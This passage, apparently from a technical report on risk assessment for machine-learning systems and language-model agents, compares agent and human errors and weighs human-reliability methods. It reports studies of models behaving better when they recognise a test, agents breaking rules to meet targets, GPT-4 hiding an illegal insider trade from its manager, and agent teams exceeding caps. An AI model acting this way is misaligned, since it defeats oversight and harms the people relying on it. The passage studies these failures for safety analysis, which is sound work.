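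Failures that the grader misses are harder to detect because they are recorded as successes. If the grader misses a fraction m of failures and m is one half, 30,000 demands with no recorded failures provide only as much evidence as 15,000 would with a grader that misses nothing. The upper bound on the failure probability then doubles from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. Testers can measure m by planting outputs they know to be wrong and counting how many pass, but the planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones. When one language model grades another, both may accept the same wrong answer. For that kind of mistake m is 1, and further tests with the same grader will not reveal it.

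HIP-LLM assumes a perfect grader, and Salako and Muhammad's 2026 analysis does not account for errors in the reference answers. Anyone using either method has to correct for grading errors separately.

### Variants and leaked questions

Test writers often produce many demands by varying a few. If 30,000 demands consist of 3,000 situations in ten versions each, and the versions of a situation always pass or fail together, the bound is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. When the versions are only partly dependent, a common approximation divides the number of demands by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 demands provide about as much evidence as 5,500 independent ones.

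When a test has failures, dependence shows up as failures clustered in a few families, as in Kelly and colleagues' questions. A test without failures offers no such evidence, so the analyst has to judge dependence from how the testers built the questions. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) deals with assessments that do not assume independence.

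Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. RACE, the source of the RACE-H questions, was released in 2017, years before any of the models in the HIP-LLM study existed. If half of 30,000 questions had leaked and the model recalled every answer, only the other 15,000 would count as evidence of its reliability. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, since a model that relies on recall will do worse on them. An image classifier has the same problem if neighbouring frames from one drive are in both the training and test sets.

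### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve in a proof test, a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, because test prompts often contain clues such as invented company names or unusually tidy files. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to separate test transcripts from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

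A model's recognition that it is being tested makes an estimate of its failure probability unreliable only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

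In the difficulty function, looking like a test is a feature of the input that real demands lack. Failure-free results on inputs with this feature therefore put no limit on failures in use. If a model recognised 60% of 30,000 test demands as tests and behaved better on them, only the other 12,000 would count, and the bound would rise to one in 4,000.

The clearest sign that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is a failure rate that rises when testers remove clues that it is being tested but leave the task unchanged. The model's written reasoning may also mention a test, but a model can recognise one without writing so. Testers can avoid many of these clues by replaying recorded demands from real use, as long as the model's actions cannot affect anything real.

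The risk that a system behaves differently under test depends on the kind of failure. An agent that sometimes breaks rules may do so less often when it recognises a test, in which case testing will understate the probability of failure. A network that misses pedestrians in fog can't recognise a test, so its results are subject only to the more ordinary errors in the operational profile, in grading and in assuming that tests are independent.

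## Treating the network as a human operator

A nuclear risk model needs the probability that a control-room crew will misread an emergency, but nobody can run 30,000 trials on a crew to measure it. Human reliability analysis estimates this probability by starting from a general error rate for the type of task and adjusting it for the circumstances. An analyst could use the same structure for a neural network, and could also reuse the numbers, but the case for reusing the numbers is much weaker.

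### A general error rate, adjusted for context

SPAR-H, a method that analysts at the NRC and in the industry use widely, divides work into diagnosis and action. Its nominal error probabilities are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, according to Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The analyst then rates eight features of the situation, such as stress, training and the quality of the displays, and each rating has a multiplier:

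Human error probability = nominal probability × multiplier 1 × ... × multiplier 8

Suppose both of the boiler's automatic channels have failed, and an operator has about half an hour to notice the rising pressure and shut off the burner by hand. High stress doubles the operator's probability of error in both diagnosis and action, and the poor pressure display multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10.

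- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

SPAR-H adds the two, so the operator fails about one time in five. If one channel failure in ten is shared, the boiler explodes about once in 9,000 years without an operator and about once in 46,000 years with this one. A good display would reduce the operator's error probability to 0.022 and the explosion rate to about once in 420,000 years, provided that whatever disabled the channels did not also disable the display.

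Multiplying the error probability by each factor can give a result above 1 when several factors are unfavourable. If the operator has only 20 minutes, SPAR-H applies a further multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time, and the diagnosis probability comes to 2. With three or more unfavourable factors, the method therefore multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by 200, become about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67.

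Engineers also disagree about whether context effects multiply. An NRC review examined the basis for adding them instead. If the effects add, stress contributes 1 and the poor display 9 on top of a baseline of 1, so the combined multiplier is 11 instead of 20, and the probability of a diagnosis error in the half-hour case drops from 0.2 to 0.11.

The numbers vary in quality. The diagnosis rate comes from THERP, a 1983 handbook on nuclear control rooms, which puts a crew's probability of failing to diagnose an abnormal event at 1 in the first minute, 0.1 at 20 minutes and 0.01 at 30. The multipliers for complexity come from the number of alarms sounding at once. The developers had no error rates for teamwork, so in 1995 they guessed that poor teamwork was about as harmful as missing procedures and gave it a multiplier of 10. They later cut this to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. Most of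 the multipliers below 1, which lower the failure probability under good conditions, are expert estimates with no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman warn that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

### Situations that make the error likely

Analysts using ATHEANA, another NRC method, look for an error-forcing context, a combination of plant and working conditions in which even a competent crew will probably make a particular mistake. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, where a relief valve stuck open but its control room light went out because the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument showed a high water level, and the operators had learned to avoid overfilling that part of the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling that the core needed.

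The analyst lists such contexts and calculates:

P(error) = Σ P(context) × P(error in that context)

This sum has the same form as the average of the difficulty function over the operational profile, with contexts in place of inputs. Garrett and Apostolakis borrowed the idea for software for much the same reason.

Suppose the instruments mislead the crew in one emergency out of 200, and the crew then errs half the time. In every other emergency it errs once in 1,000. The crew's overall error probability is about 0.0025 + 0.001 = 0.0035 per emergency, and emergencies with misleading instruments account for over 70% of it. A SPAR-H analysis of typical conditions would miss most of the risk, and so would a few hundred simulator sessions with ordinary emergencies. ATHEANA's weakness is that experts have to estimate the probabilities and, as with software, may overlook a context.

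### Why the method appeals to people modelling AI

Human reliability analysis assumes from the start that performance depends on context, while conventional reliability methods treat that dependence as a nuisance. This assumption suits a language model, whose success can change with the wording of a request or the look of a computer desktop.

Human reliability analysis also needs no design record, because analysts do not derive an operator's error rate from the structure of the operator's brain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point about models in an October 2026 essay, arguing that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific code path but cannot tie a model's behaviour to its weights or training data (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

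A third reason to treat the network as a human operator is that human reliability methods cover the kind of work it does. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and gives each its own failure modes. A language model that reads a list of alarms and recommends a response must do most of these. Hardware databases have no entry for a component that receives every signal correctly but draws the wrong conclusion.

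### Operator, software or insider

Few specialists go as far as giving the AI system a human error probability. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, write about the people who work alongside AI. They suggest fitting the system into the factors that existing methods have for interface quality, task complexity or operator training. The teamwork factor could also apply if analysts come to regard the system as more like a person, which seemed to them "like science fiction at the moment".

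All four options adjust the operator's error probability and leave the analyst to model the AI system's own failures elsewhere. Suppose a model advises the boiler operator and is sometimes wrong. The closest existing rating is "missing or misleading" for the interface, which multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 50, to 0.5, so the operator would follow bad advice half the time. The multiplier comes from a THERP entry about a manual control that works the opposite way from what people expect, so it is weak evidence of how operators respond to wrong advice in a fluent paragraph. Skogstad and colleagues acknowledge that the existing values would not have been set with AI in mind, and would ideally create new task types and factors for it.

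Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, instead separates conventional machine learning from language models. He thinks engineers can largely treat conventional machine learning as deterministic software, because they can check, to a certain extent, that it gives the same output for the same input. His example is a learned controller that keeps the level in a chemical tank where a conventional controller could not. Engineers can accept its failures if they restrict its inputs and outputs, test it for that use and keep a separate safety system behind it. He treats language models differently because they can make things up. An AI engineer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, he writes, while nuclear process control needs failure rates around one in a million.

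Repeatability is a weak basis for this division. A network with a blind spot repeats its mistake consistently, and operators can run a language model so that its output is repeatable too. Bye's other criterion, confinement, is a better basis. The tank controller takes a few numbers as input and moves one valve, so testers can cover its conditions, which nobody can do for a model that accepts any text.

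The 94% is an illustration, and the 6% error rate it implies would be 60,000 times the nuclear target. But SPAR-H's nominal error rate for human diagnosis is 10,000 times that target, and nuclear plants still employ operators, backed by automatic systems and physical barriers. A language model with a 6% error rate therefore can't be the only safeguard, though its failure could still be a basic event in a fault tree that has other protection. Bye would keep human reliability methods for the people in the system, since most modern methods start from the person's role, whatever technology that person is using.

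The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to the human analogy as such. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. It accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions but rejects the idea of an AI copilot. One reason is responsibility, which must stay with the designer. Another is that pilots need to know how their equipment malfunctions, and AI malfunctions differently from a person. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) repeats the principle and advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant". (Bye's subtitle refers to "Human-AI Teams", so the vocabulary has not settled.)

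Neither FAA document discusses error probabilities for AI, and the principle does not forbid multiplying a base rate by a context factor. But the claim about malfunctions matters here. If a network fails in different circumstances from a person, an analyst who uses a multiplier measured on people will look for failures in the wrong circumstances.

Nadella argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage powerful employees by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. He would apply the same controls to models and add an emergency brake that lets an authorized person stop a model mid-task.

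This is management advice and includes no failure probability. An employer can require two signatures on large payments without estimating how often accountants steal. The controls do change other parts of the risk model. Limited privileges can remove some accident sequences, and the brake adds a second event, the person's failure to stop the model in time, under an AND gate.

Human reliability analysis applies directly to the second event, the supervisor's failure to stop the agent, because it concerns a person. By THERP's figures, someone with half an hour to diagnose a problem fails to do so about once in 100 times. If the agent can delete a database ten seconds after going wrong, human supervision deserves no credit as a safeguard. Skogstad and colleagues describe how people who monitor a system for long periods come to trust it, react more slowly and intervene less often. A fixed probability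 can't represent this gradual change.

### Moving the numbers to a model

The SPAR-H factors have at best loose equivalents for a language model:

| SPAR-H factor | Multiplier for diagnosis, worst to best | Nearest equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | certain error to 0.01 | limit on running time or length of reasoning |
| Stress | 5 to 1 | none obvious |
| Complexity | 5 to 0.1 | number of steps or simultaneous alarms |
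| Experience and training | 10 to 0.5 | how well the training data cover the situation |
| Procedures | 50 to 0.5 | instructions in the prompt |
| Interface | 50 to 0.5 | format and quality of the input |
| Fitness for duty | certain error to 1 | none obvious, unless a faulty chip counts |
| Work processes | 2 to 0.8 | how the surrounding software divides and checks the work |

Even where an equivalent exists, the size of its effect may differ. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' desktop tests, vague instructions multiplied the odds of failing at least one of three runs by about 1.7 for the GPT-5 agent and 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. SPAR-H's multiplier for poor procedures is 5. The gap proves little, because a vague request for a desktop task is very different from a badly written emergency procedure, but the SPAR-H table would not have given either figure for the agents.

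The base rates do not transfer to networks either. The 0.01 for diagnosis applies to trained crews in a control room with 30 minutes to think. If an analyst used it for a language model and multiplied it by 0.5 for "high experience" because the model had been trained on a lot of text, the resulting probability of 0.005 would have no evidence behind it.

Calibrating the method for a model means measuring the multipliers again on that model. Suppose the model fails about once in 100 runs under good conditions, and the analyst wants each multiplier to within about 30%. That takes about 100 failures per condition, or 10,000 runs under good conditions and fewer where failures are more common. Testing eight factors one at a time takes nine conditions, including the baseline. Testing every pair of factors, to check whether their effects multiply, adds 28 conditions, for a total of at most 370,000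 runs.

At one minute per run, with 100 runs in parallel, the testing would take under three days. If each run cost ten cents, the total would be $37,000. Judging the outputs would cost more, because one person spending a minute on each would need about three years of full-time work. The runs also have to cover thousands of different scenarios.

Running the same programme with people is not feasible. A simulator that ran one crew through an hour-long scenario eight times a day, 250 days a year, would need five years for the baseline and up to 185 years for everything. Boring, in *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*, expected computer simulations of operators to bring significant savings, because screening new equipment in a real simulator requires control-room staff. Some human data are nearly impossible to collect. Boring and Blackman note that THERP has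 little on extreme stress, partly because of the ethics of such experiments, and that the two methods THERP and SPAR-H give error probabilities for diagnosis under extreme stress that differ fivefold (0.25 and 0.05 respectively). Testers can expose a model to false alarms and dead sensors as often as they like, as long as its actions reach only a simulation.

Ten thousand runs of one model, however, resemble 10,000 tests of a single operator, so the resulting multipliers would describe only that version of the model. THERP's figures are meant to describe trained crews in general, and Skogstad and colleagues point out that analysts still cite them four decades later and in other industries.

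Because a model is easy to test, the analyst also has much less need for multipliers. SPAR-H uses them because no one can observe crews in every combination of circumstances. With a model, the analyst can often test the combination itself and weight the result by how often that combination occurs, as in the error-forcing calculation. Multipliers would still help with circumstances that are hard to reproduce, such as a fire that has destroyed half the sensors and garbled the readings from the rest. The analyst would then have to defend, without data, the assumption that the effects combine outside the tested range as they do inside it.

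## How errors by language-model agents and by people compare

An error multiplier from a control-room study is useful for a language-model agent only if the same circumstances raise the agent's error rate by about the same factor. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models on text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared the results with published data on people. One was the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. When word and colour disagreed, people's error rate rose from 2.4% to 7.5%, about threefold, while the models' rate rose from 7.4% to 44.5%, about sixfold. Tripling the models' baseline would have predicted 22% errors, half the observed rate.

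Most of these models were small. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, much closer to the 5-point rise for people. A human multiplier can therefore be badly wrong for one model and nearly right for another.

### Similar mistakes on different tasks

People and models can make the same kinds of mistake and still fail on different occasions. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept any edited program that produced exactly that answer.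 They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers from people and for 51% to 63% of those from two open-weight models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

The edited programs suggest what the solver got wrong. The most common mistake among both people and models was to base the rule on the wrong feature, for instance recolouring the rightmost object when the correct rule was to recolour the rarest one. This mistake accounted for 45% of the human errors that a program could reproduce and 43% to 64% of the models'. Both groups also tended to choose rules simpler than the correct one.

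But people and the models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among the models it was 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four configurations were the same model at different effort settings, which must raise that figure.

Complexity ratings in human reliability analysis describe what people find hard, so they are a weak guide to where an agent will fail. Because people and agents often fail on different tasks, a person is a useful check on an agent's work. People failed on 40% of single attempts and the better model on 19%, so both would fail on about 8% of puzzles if their failures were independent. Their failures are positively correlated, so the real share is somewhat higher.

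### Wording, pressure and authority

People often choose a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 lives over a gamble, but choose the gamble when the same programme is described as certain death for 400 people. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on choices like this, without a reasoning step. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after little or no extra reading. However, the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

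In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a fairer comparison, in which 20 models and 360 people chose between the same gambles. Conversational models reacted more than people did to gain and loss wording, while models trained in mathematical reasoning hardly reacted to it.

Extra information had no consistent effect in Chandramouli and Gernand's test. When GPT-4.1 could read four cards about the options, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. (Most cards counted against the gamble, which may account for part of GPT-4.1's improvement.)

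*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested high-stakes advice and found that two wordings of the same facts produced substantially more disagreement than repeated runs of one wording, so randomness in the output doesn't explain the effect of wording. Each wording is therefore a separate input with its own θ, and the operational profile has to include the wordings that users will choose.

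A conflict between a target and a rule can change an agent's behaviour much more abruptly. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage an investment portfolio for 30 periods, with a limit on how much they could hold in one asset and a return target that rose every ten periods. No model broke the limit in the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and seven of the eight models broke the limit in 90% to 100% of their decisions over the next ten periods. No model broke the limit in control runs with a constant target.

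No multiplier can represent this jump, because the baseline is zero. ATHEANA's sum over contexts, each with its own error probability, fits better. If one period in 20 has an unreachable target and the agent breaks the rule in 90% of those periods, the overall probability is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. However many tests used ordinary targets, they would show no failures. The error probability also depends on the rule. GPT-5.4 broke the portfolio limit in every decision after the first rise, but it never set a wage below the legal minimum, even when a cost target required one.

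People also bend rules to meet targets, but Ling and colleagues had no human group, so their experiment can't show whether people or models do so more readily. *GAIN* (2026) allows that comparison because seven crowdworkers, following the same instructions as the models, chose whether to comply, deviate or ask a superior in each of 1,200 conflicts between a rule and a goal.

Agents can also hide what they have done. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure from a manager for results, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from that manager. Any safeguard that relied on the agent's own report would have failed at the same time as the agent.

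In 828 one-off cases, Ling and colleagues varied the source of the pressure while keeping the decision the same. Six of the eight models broke rules 1.4 to 2.2 times as often when the user asked them to as when nobody did, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 showed no increase. However, every model refused a direct request to exceed the portfolio limit, yet two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a return target to meet. Testing whether an agent refuses improper requests is therefore a poor way to predict what it does without them.

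In Stanley Milgram's well-known obedience experiment, participants gave what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 replication in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, as participants, also gave escalating shocks. But language models are trained on text about Milgram's experiment, and in the 41,904 trials behind *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some textbook effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. An agent's obedience in a famous study is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a bad order from a shift supervisor.

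### Models in place of a control-room crew

Some researchers also use this similarity to let language models stand in for people. Human reliability methods have little data on how discussion within a crew leads to mistakes. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such data by simulating the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 played the crew in each simulation. Each round began with new plant events from the historical timeline, and then each agent read the whole conversation and added to it.

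The simulated Three Mile Island crews took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. That average covers the 10 of 23 usable runs that met all the historical criteria, but the others took about as long.

This agreement is partly the result of a hidden moderator steering the crew. After each round, another model compared the agents' behaviour with the historical record, and the moderator privately corrected any agent that had diagnosed the fault or begun a recovery too early. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents did these things substantially earlier than the real crew, so much of the 134.8 minutes is due to the moderator. Dissent was also completely suppressed in all 42 usable runs of the two accidents, but the role prompts had already specified each agent's rank and tendency to defer.

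Using models this way assumes that they make mistakes for the same reasons as human operators. The need for a moderator is evidence against that, at least for this model. The model's training data may also have included how the accidents ended, since both are among the best documented in history. For an accident that hasn't happened, the moderator would have no record to enforce. An unmoderated crew that corrects itself too readily would then give an error probability that is too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a risk model. Unmoderated runs would be useful evidence if the plant employed agents as operators and the accident was not in the model's training data.

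### Confidence, long tasks and memory

A model, like a crew, can be very sure of a wrong diagnosis. In Hou and colleagues' study, models answered 65.9% of two-choice general-knowledge questions correctly, with an average confidence of 85.9%. People answered 72.2% correctly, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

For a supervisor, it matters more whether low confidence marks the wrong answers. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people reported more confidence in the right one about 71% of the time and models about 57% (chance is 50%). The probabilities the models assigned to the two options distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as people's stated confidence did. A review that starts only when the agent reports doubt would therefore miss many errors, and software that reads the token probabilities might catch more. The gap was again smaller among the largest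 models, though nine models are too few to be certain.

Agents do not tire, but their performance can fall as text accumulates. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites tests in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on less than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. They failed mostly by losing track of the objective and repeating useless steps. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites an average performance drop of 39% across six tasks when models received their instructions in pieces instead of all at once. Long tasks were the hardest of nine categories in the computer-use tests in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), with a success rate of 28.3%.

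Starting a fresh session reverses this deterioration, much as repairing a valve reverses its wear. Suppose an agent's chance of an error rises steadily from 1% on its first step to 5% after 100 steps, an average of 3%. If the operator starts a fresh session every 20 steps, the average falls to 1.4%. However, each new session has only the notes saved from the previous one.

A technician who nearly caused an accident on Monday will probably remember it on Tuesday, but an agent will not unless somebody has built it a memory store, as Ling and colleagues did for their 30-period runs. Analysts should therefore check what the agent stores before giving it credit for learning from near misses.

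Evidence on whether agents persist with a mistake is mixed. Xiao and colleagues' agents abandoned the wrong diagnosis sooner than the real crew did. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, however, cites work on long tasks in which agents seldom detected or undid an early error, so it affected everything that followed. The length of the task or the model's familiarity with the accident may explain the difference.

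### Skill that does not run from hard to easy

Licensing examinations for people rest on the reasonable assumption that somebody who can do the hard problems can do the easy ones. Hou and colleagues' digit test shows how this can fail for models. Models repeated nine digits in order correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 32.7% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% for people. An examiner who had seen only the nine-digit results would have expected models to make almost no errors on the three-digit lists. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the long lists did not test their memory.

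This unevenness is smaller in larger models but has not disappeared. The best model on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions still got some wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, GPT 5.5 led or tied for the lead in seven of nine categories of computer task, but each strong agent had a weak category that was not visible in its average. Tests of an agent should therefore include the routine tasks it will face, in roughly the same proportions.

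Language models' errors are uneven partly because the models learn by predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. It decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A person decoding the cipher letter by letter would face the same task in both cases. A year later, the same group repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. It performed much better overall but was still more accurate on likely text.

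Both models are old, and the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. The effect is a concern for a PRA because accidents produce unlikely text. Lists of normal readings are far more common than lists in which two sensors disagree, so a model might classify a list with conflicting readings as normal. Testers can check for this by giving the agent pairs of logs that require the same steps, one with ordinary content and one with strange content.

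### Teams in which nobody checks

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The teams achieved more of the business goals but were worse at following the rules of behaviour that developers had trained into the model. One might instead have expected agents working together to catch one another's errors.

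Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, all running the same Claude model. The agents had to build a program that decides from hospital records which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because treating even the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445.

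With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An analyst therefore cannot predict a team's failure rate from the single agent's, or from the same team's record on another task.

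Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, an idea psychologists developed in the 1960s to explain why a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each coder in a team mostly kept to its own module. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap on the sepsis job from 24 points to 4.

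That figure should be treated with caution because the model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome in advance, which may have influenced its labels. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The pattern is familiar from people, but no human team did either job, so the experiment didn't measure whether agents are worse.

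The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, one coder who had the authority to change any file. On the sepsis job this restored the single agent's level of safety for every model, and on the recommender it came within a few points for all but Opus 4.6. These measures did not reliably help:

- reviewers for each coder's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
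- an instruction that every coder was personally responsible for safety
- a rule that coders must report concerns to the manager
- a group chat, although it helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis job

Given these results, it is safer to treat a coder and a reviewer as one component and test them as a team. An analyst who instead draws them under an AND gate, so that a dangerous program gets through only if both miss the problem, needs evidence to justify the credit this gives the team.

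A team can break a rule even when none of its members does. In an experiment in *EAIR* (2026), customer-service agents could each approve payments of up to $20, with a team cap of $40 for the quarter. The team exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each permitted individually. A fault tree with one basic event per agent would contain no failure in those 47 runs. An ordinary program that adds up the payments would have prevented these overruns.

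### Safety practices written for people

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety practices for people suit agents built on generative models. They matched each item in the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, with a cause of error in agents. They matched fatigue with more context than the model can process, and stress with an environment that changes faster than the model can respond. They ran no experiments, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they matched lack of assertiveness with output that the next component can't use.

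More usefully, Bellay and colleagues recommend a system approach to agents' errors, much as Adelard does for AI in nuclear plants. This approach accepts that individuals will make mistakes and changes their surroundings so that fewer mistakes do harm. The person approach instead blames the individual and responds with training, awareness campaigns or discipline.

Their proposal to hand data-heavy subtasks to separate agents, which keeps the main agent's context short, fits later findings on long histories. Their suggestion to use critic agents to watch for dangerous behaviour looks weaker after Srinivasan and colleagues' results with reviewers, unless one agent also has the authority to repair the whole system.

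Discipline works partly because people have something to lose. A boiler operator who ignores rising pressure may be injured, dismissed or prosecuted, but an agent faces none of this. Risk analysts should therefore not assume that an agent has the caution that danger gives people. Nor should they assume that agents are indifferent to targets, since Ling and colleagues' agents broke rules to meet their targets even though they gained nothing by meeting them.

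An agent's speed also limits what a supervisor can do. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs a minute to check one, the person can check one in ten. If errors are spread evenly over the actions, at least 90% of the errors take effect unchecked. The real crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to correct its diagnosis, and an agent at that pace would have taken over 1,200 actions in the same time. Human supervision deserves credit mainly for the actions that the software holds back until somebody approves them.

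Agents cost less to test than crews, and testers can repeat a test on an agent exactly because it has no memory of the last run. Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models, starting a new conversation for each choice, and 792 from their students, who could see each scenario for the first time only once. Testers can therefore measure an agent's θ for a single input directly, which nobody can do for a human operator.

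| Property | Likeness or difference | Consequence for the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | Alike in direction, but the size depends on the model | Include realistic phrasing in the operational profile |
| Pressure from targets | Probably alike, but without matched human data; agents can change abruptly | Give each such context its own error probability instead of a multiplier |
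| Deference to users and superiors | Partly alike, and uneven across rules | Test with and without an improper request |
| Persisting with a wrong diagnosis | Evidence conflicts | Do not use models to estimate how long a human crew would take |
| Stated confidence | Less informative in most smaller models | Measure how many errors a confidence-based review catches before crediting it |
| Long tasks | Different: accumulated text matters, not hours worked | Make session length a condition, and credit restarts |
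| Memory between sessions | Different: none unless somebody builds it | Give no automatic credit for learning from near misses |
| Hard and easy tasks | Different: success on hard tasks does not imply success on easy ones | Test routine demands directly |
| Improbable text | Different: errors depend on how likely the text is | Test strange readings as a separate condition |
| Teamwork | Alike in pattern: responsibility can lapse | Test the team as one component; give reviewers no AND-gate credit without evidence |
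| Personal stake | Different: an agent has nothing to lose | Do not assume caution in the face of danger |
| Speed | Different: actions can outpace checking | Credit supervision mainly for actions that wait for approval |
| Repeatable tests | Different: testers can rerun the same situation | Measure error rates on the agent instead of borrowing human ones |

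## Performance insufficiencies and triggering conditions

An unreachable target exposed a weakness in the agents that broke their portfolio limit. The weakness had stayed hidden under ordinary targets, and it came from neither a faulty chip nor a coding error. Car makers had already seen this pattern in the networks that interpret camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and they wrote standards for it. Analysts can use those standards to estimate a network's failure probability from the circumstances in which it fails.

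### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with deviations from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pothole at full speed. If the developers never wrote a requirement about bad road surfaces, the car has not malfunctioned, so applying the standard produces no safeguard. The standard also has a gap for perception networks. Under ISO 26262, developers correct every error they identify, but a network will always miss some pedestrians in new combinations of light, distance and clothing.

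ISO (2022), the international standards body, addressed both gaps in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It calls them functional insufficiencies and divides them into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, as with the potholes. A performance insufficiency is a limit on how well a component can do what they asked. ISO notes that both are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard links an insufficiency to an accident in five steps:

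1. A component has a functional insufficiency. For example, a detector seldom recognises people who are carrying large objects.
2. A triggering condition arises, such as a man carrying a mattress across the road.
3. The component produces a wrong output, in this case no detection.
4. The wrong output, alone or together with others, makes the vehicle behave hazardously, so it does not brake.
5. Harm follows if the situation allows it and nobody regains control in time.

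*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) extends the causal chain back to training, where gaps in the data or an unsuitable network design create the insufficiency. The chain can also end early, because other software may reject an implausible output before the car acts on it.

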